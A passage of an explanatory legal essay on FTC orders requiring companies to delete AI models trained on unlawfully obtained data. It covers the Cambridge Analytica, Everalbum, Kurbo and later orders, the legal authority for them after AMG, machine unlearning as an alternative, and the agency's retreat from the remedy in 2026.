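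Without that preparation, the company would have to adjust the finished model, and the result is less certain. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an attacker compared a model before and after unlearning. The attacker could sometimes tell whether a particular record had been in the training data more reliably than from the original model alone. Repeated removals can also make a model less accurate. Hutson and colleagues would not count output filters as deletion.

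Hutson and Winters conclude that unlearning rarely removes data as completely as deleting the model does, and they would keep full deletion for widespread violations.

Unlearning would therefore have changed little for Cambridge Analytica, because its algorithm learned from data collected through the app, and removing that data would have left nothing worth keeping. Everalbum had mixed its users' faces with public datasets, so it could have kept a model based on the public images, but it might have had to retrain that model from scratch. Unlearning is a real alternative in a case like the hypothetical Kurbo model, where most of the data is lawful and the company can identify the rest.

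The narrower order also deters less. If removal is cheap and complete, a company that breaks the law keeps the benefit if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it ends up roughly where it would have been had it obeyed. A fine could make up for the lost deterrence where the law allows one. The threat of full deletion if unlearning fails would preserve part of that deterrence, because only companies that could separate their data would qualify for the milder order.

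## How much legal weight do the three orders carry?

A model deletion order, whether narrow or broad, is useful only if the FTC can impose it on a company that resists. No company resisted in these three cases. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, and Everalbum, Weight Watchers and Kurbo agreed to the terms of their orders. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion, that nobody had challenged the FTC's authority to order it, and that no statute or regulation dealt with it specifically.

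### What each order binds

Each order binds the company it names. Cambridge Analytica's lasts for 20 years. If a company violates a final FTC order, such as Cambridge Analytica's or Everalbum's, a federal court can impose civil penalties and issue an injunction. Kurbo's order came from a court, so violating it could also be contempt of court.

The orders have much less force against anyone else. A company can accept settlement terms that no court would have imposed, perhaps because a trial would cost more than the model is worth. Everalbum shows a later judge only that the FTC asked for deletion and one company agreed without admitting the allegations. Kurbo carries slightly more weight because a federal court approved the deletion clause. But a judge who approves a settlement broadly considers whether it is fair and lawful, and doesn't decide whether the government would have won the same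 terms at trial.

Only the Cambridge Analytica order came with a written opinion on the law. The company did not agree to the order, though Wilf-Townsend calls it a consent order in a footnote. Because the company defaulted, the Commission could treat the facts as settled, but it still had to explain why they broke the law. The FTC can cite that explanation in its own later cases. A court would read it as the agency's view of its powers and reach its own conclusion.

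Settlements can still change how companies behave. Wilf-Townsend, citing a 2014 article by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, notes that the FTC enforces privacy almost entirely through settlements. Solove and Hartzog argued that privacy lawyers study them much as they would study court decisions. A lawyer advising an app company in 2022 would have been foolish to ignore the Everalbum order. But settlements have this influence only if companies expect the FTC to seek the same terms again.

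### The opinion's reasoning

In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips analyzes liability carefully, asking for each of the three false claims what the company said, whether it was untrue, and whether it mattered to consumers. The law presumes that an express claim matters, and the company had not disputed this, so Phillips did not need evidence that the promise not to collect identifiable information mattered. Phillips nevertheless points out that the promise appeared only after half of the survey participants had refused access to their data, and infers that it probably changed many people's decisions.

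The section on remedy contains much less argument. Phillips relies mainly on *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a television commercial that faked a shaving-cream demonstration. The Court let the FTC write an order broad enough to stop the company from using similar tricks in other advertisements. That ruling supports the parts of the Cambridge Analytica order that forbid future lies about privacy, but it is weaker support for ordering a company to destroy something it has already made. Phillips describes the deletion clause but does not defend it.

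The opinion's findings could support an argument for deleting the algorithm. If the false promise persuaded people to hand over their data, and Kogan trained the algorithm on that data, then the algorithm was partly a product of the deception. Deletion would also make it easier to enforce the separate ban on benefiting from the data. Phillips makes neither argument, and nobody was there to ask for one. The bankruptcy trustee commented on the draft order, but the resulting changes concerned access to the company's records.

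In a 2021 article that Wilf-Townsend quotes, Slaughter and two colleagues later offered the rationale that the Commission may order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". The standard is sensible, but one could object that an order covering any model trained even partly on tainted data isn't tailored at all.

### Where the authority might come from

In their early draft from 2022, Hutson and Winters write that the FTC can obtain model deletion either by negotiating it in a settlement, as it did with Everalbum and Kurbo, or by seeking it from a company that has violated an earlier final order.

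Cambridge Analytica didn't settle, and the FTC didn't accuse it of violating an earlier order, so it fits neither of the routes the draft describes. The FTC instead used its basic power under Section 5 to issue an order after its own adjudication. The draft therefore omits the route behind the first model-deletion order. Of the three routes, it is the only one the FTC could use against an unwilling company on a first offence without going to court.

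The FTC got its deletion clauses through settlements, which show little about what it could win if negotiations failed. For cases that don't settle, Hutson and Winters point to two provisions of the FTC Act. Section 5(l) lets a federal court grant injunctions and "further equitable relief" when it enforces a final order. Section 19 lets a court redress injury to consumers, for example by refunding money or returning property. Section 5(l) fits model deletion better, because deleting a model doesn't refund money or return property.

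The FTC had a good opportunity to use the repeat-offender route in its 2019 case against Facebook, which it accused of violating a 2012 order, but it let the company keep its face recognition technology.

#### AMG and Section 13(b)

The remaining possibility is a federal court injunction under Section 13(b), an order governing what a company does next. According to Bloomberg Law's *AMG Holding Still Has FTC Scrambling as Footing Shifts* (2024), the agency had for decades also used this section to make companies give up money. The Supreme Court ended that practice in April 2021, when it held 9–0 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not authorise equitable monetary relief, such as restitution or disgorgement of money a company has already taken.

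In the draft, Hutson and Winters take two positions on whether the FTC can seek model deletion under Section 13(b) after AMG. In their account of the agency's authority, they write without qualification that AMG prevents it. Later, when they argue for better privacy laws, they stress that AMG restricted monetary remedies and that model deletion is not monetary. If the later point is right, AMG does not support their earlier claim.

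Hutson and Winters seem to have resolved this in the published article. Wilf-Townsend cites it in arguing that AMG should not affect model deletion, because the remedy takes no money and prevents future use of the model. The Supreme Court had said expressly that Section 13(b) still allows other forward-looking relief. In the Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski finds it ironic that "disgorgement" may be a misnomer that saves the remedy, since AMG would be a much bigger obstacle if deletion really were disgorgement.

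This reading is probably correct, but a company could argue against it. FTC officials have defended the remedy in backward-looking terms. Chopra said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which sounds like disgorgement. Also, Section 13(b) applies only when the FTC has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. If a company has corrected its privacy notice and stopped collecting the data, but still uses a harmless food-recommendation model trained on it, the FTC would have to explain how using the model continues the violation. It would have an easier case against a model that reveals personal information or identifies people without their consent.

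Even if a court can order deletion, it doesn't have to. Under Section 13(b), it weighs both parties' interests and the public interest. Wilf-Townsend calls this essentially a policy inquiry, and it lets a company argue that deletion is out of proportion to the wrong.

AMG matters less to the three original orders than the attention it gets might suggest. Only Kurbo's came from a federal court, and all three would survive even on the draft's more pessimistic reading, because two rest on consent and the third on Section 5. The uncertainty is about whether a similar order would hold up if a future company contested it.

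### The case for a statute

Partly because of this doubt, Hutson and Winters want legislators to write model deletion into statute. In the draft, they suggest extending it beyond consumer protection to discrimination and intellectual property law.

They also point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as a useful precedent. The SEC relied for years on disgorgement, and after the Supreme Court limited that power in 2017 and 2020, Congress strengthened it by statute. Congress could give the FTC similar help after AMG, although Bloomberg Law warned in 2024 that one amendment might not settle the matter.

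The Copyright Act expressly says a court "may order the destruction" of articles used to make unlawful copies. The *New York Times* relies on this provision in its lawsuit against OpenAI to seek the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles. Wilf-Townsend thinks the wording plausibly covers a model that can reproduce copyrighted text. But the judge would still have discretion, and the newspaper would have to satisfy the usual test for an injunction, which includes showing that money would not be enough. A statute of the kind Hutson and Winters want could likewise give courts the power to order deletion without settling when they should use it.

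The FTC could also write a rule. In August 2022 it asked for public comment on possible commercial surveillance rules, including a remedy that would stop companies from profiting from unlawful practices involving automated systems. It had not adopted such a rule by 2025. Wilf-Townsend is less insistent on new law than Hutson and Winters, and thinks courts could develop a fair doctrine from their existing powers.

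### The later orders

After Kurbo, the FTC used the remedy more often. Wilf-Townsend lists seven further orders up to January 2025:

| Company | Date of order | Subject of the case | Models to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | June 2023 | Home-security camera recordings | Any developed even partly from staff review and annotation of the recordings, unless deletion is technically infeasible |
| Edmodo | June 2023 | Children's data on an education platform | Any developed even partly with the data at issue |
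| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Face recognition in shops | Any derived even partly from the customer photos and videos used in the system |
| X-Mode | April 2024 | Location data | Any developed even partly with specified data |
| Avast | June 2024 | Browsing data | Any developed based on specified data |
| Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics | January 2025 | Location data | Similar to X-Mode |

The list shows that the clause had become a normal part of FTC settlements and that companies larger than Everalbum would accept it. It adds little to the legal argument, because these companies settled too. Judges approved the orders against Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid after AMG, so they evidently saw no obvious bar to the remedy, but no party had argued that there was one.

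The FTC also adjusted the wording in the Ring order, adding an exception, absent from the first three orders, for deletion that is technically infeasible. This could matter a great deal to a company that can't trace which recordings went into which model.

The FTC also did not use the remedy every time. It left model deletion out of its January 2025 settlement with the video game maker Cognosphere, although it alleged that the company had collected data unlawfully. An FTC official had told CyberScoop in July 2023 that the choice depended on the facts of each case. That is reasonable, but it means the earlier orders did not commit the FTC to requiring model deletion in later cases.

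The FTC stepped up its use of model deletion after the Supreme Court's AMG ruling took away its main way of recovering money, and Kaminski suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement. This explanation doesn't quite fit Everalbum, because the FTC announced that settlement three months before the ruling, but it works better for the orders that followed.

#### Wrongly made and wrongly used

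Rite Aid is the most important of the later orders because the complaint concerned how the company used a technology, not unlawful collection of data. Frazier and Lee (2026) stress this difference in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for suspected criminals, and the FTC alleged that the system was biased and wrongly flagged customers. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes the case as the FTC's first use of its unfairness power against allegedly discriminatory AI.

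Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, builds a broader argument on this difference in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. According to Jotwell's review, Lee thinks the FTC has been using two remedies that "happen to share the same mechanics". The first applies when a company wrongly made a model, and takes away what it gained from unlawful data. The second works like a product recall, for models that a company wrongly used. A regulator can recall a dangerous heater to keep it from hurting people, even if its maker did nothing dishonest.

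All three original orders belong to the first kind. The Kurbo complaint, for instance, does not allege that any model gave children bad advice. An enforcer who wanted a lawfully trained but dangerous model deleted would therefore find little support in these orders and have to start from Rite Aid.

The recall theory may have the stronger legal basis. It aims to prevent future injury, which is the purpose of an injunction, so the argument that AMG blocks it is weaker. But it also implies following the customs of product recalls, which usually escalate from warnings and repairs to refunds and a halt in sales. Deletion would come near the end of that sequence, yet the three orders required it without trying milder steps first.

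The Rite Aid order also went further than the early orders by requiring the company to tell third parties that had received its data to delete the data and any models trained on it. This addresses one of Lee's practical worries, that the company in front of the regulator may not be the one that holds the model. However, an instruction from Rite Aid does not have the legal force of an FTC order against the third party.

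### The FTC in 2026

By 2026 the agency was speaking much more cautiously about the remedy. At a privacy conference in Washington on 30 March, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He kept "all options" on the table but added that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

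Meador also said that the FTC did not want to regulate privacy proactively through its settlements and would publish guidance instead. This may matter more for the three orders than the comment about extreme measures, because their influence on other companies came from the belief that each settlement showed what the FTC would demand next time.

The FTC's recent settlements fit the change in tone. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over alleged COPPA violations but did not have to delete anything. Kurbo had paid much less under the same law and had to delete both data and models. On the day Meador spoke, the FTC also announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The settlement barred them from misrepresenting how they handle data but required no payment or deletion.

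The OkCupid case suggests that Everalbum did not set a standard. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014, without the users' knowledge and in breach of its own privacy policy. Clarifai trained models on the photos. These facts are at least as bad as Everalbum's, but an important difference is that OkCupid, which broke its promise, did not have the models, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. An order against OkCupid could still have included an instruction like Rite Aid's, but the FTC didn't ask for one.

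The FTC can also withdraw its orders. It set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, by a 2–0 vote and with the company's agreement. That order did not involve model deletion, but an analysis on Mondaq reports that the agency now considers possible misuse, without fraud or tangible harm to consumers, too weak a basis for sweeping bans on what an AI product can do. That reasoning would make a recall-style deletion order based on risk alone harder to justify. It would have less effect on an order like Cambridge Analytica's, where the FTC had established deception.

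Clarifai deleted the OkCupid material anyway. Citing Reuters, PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place".
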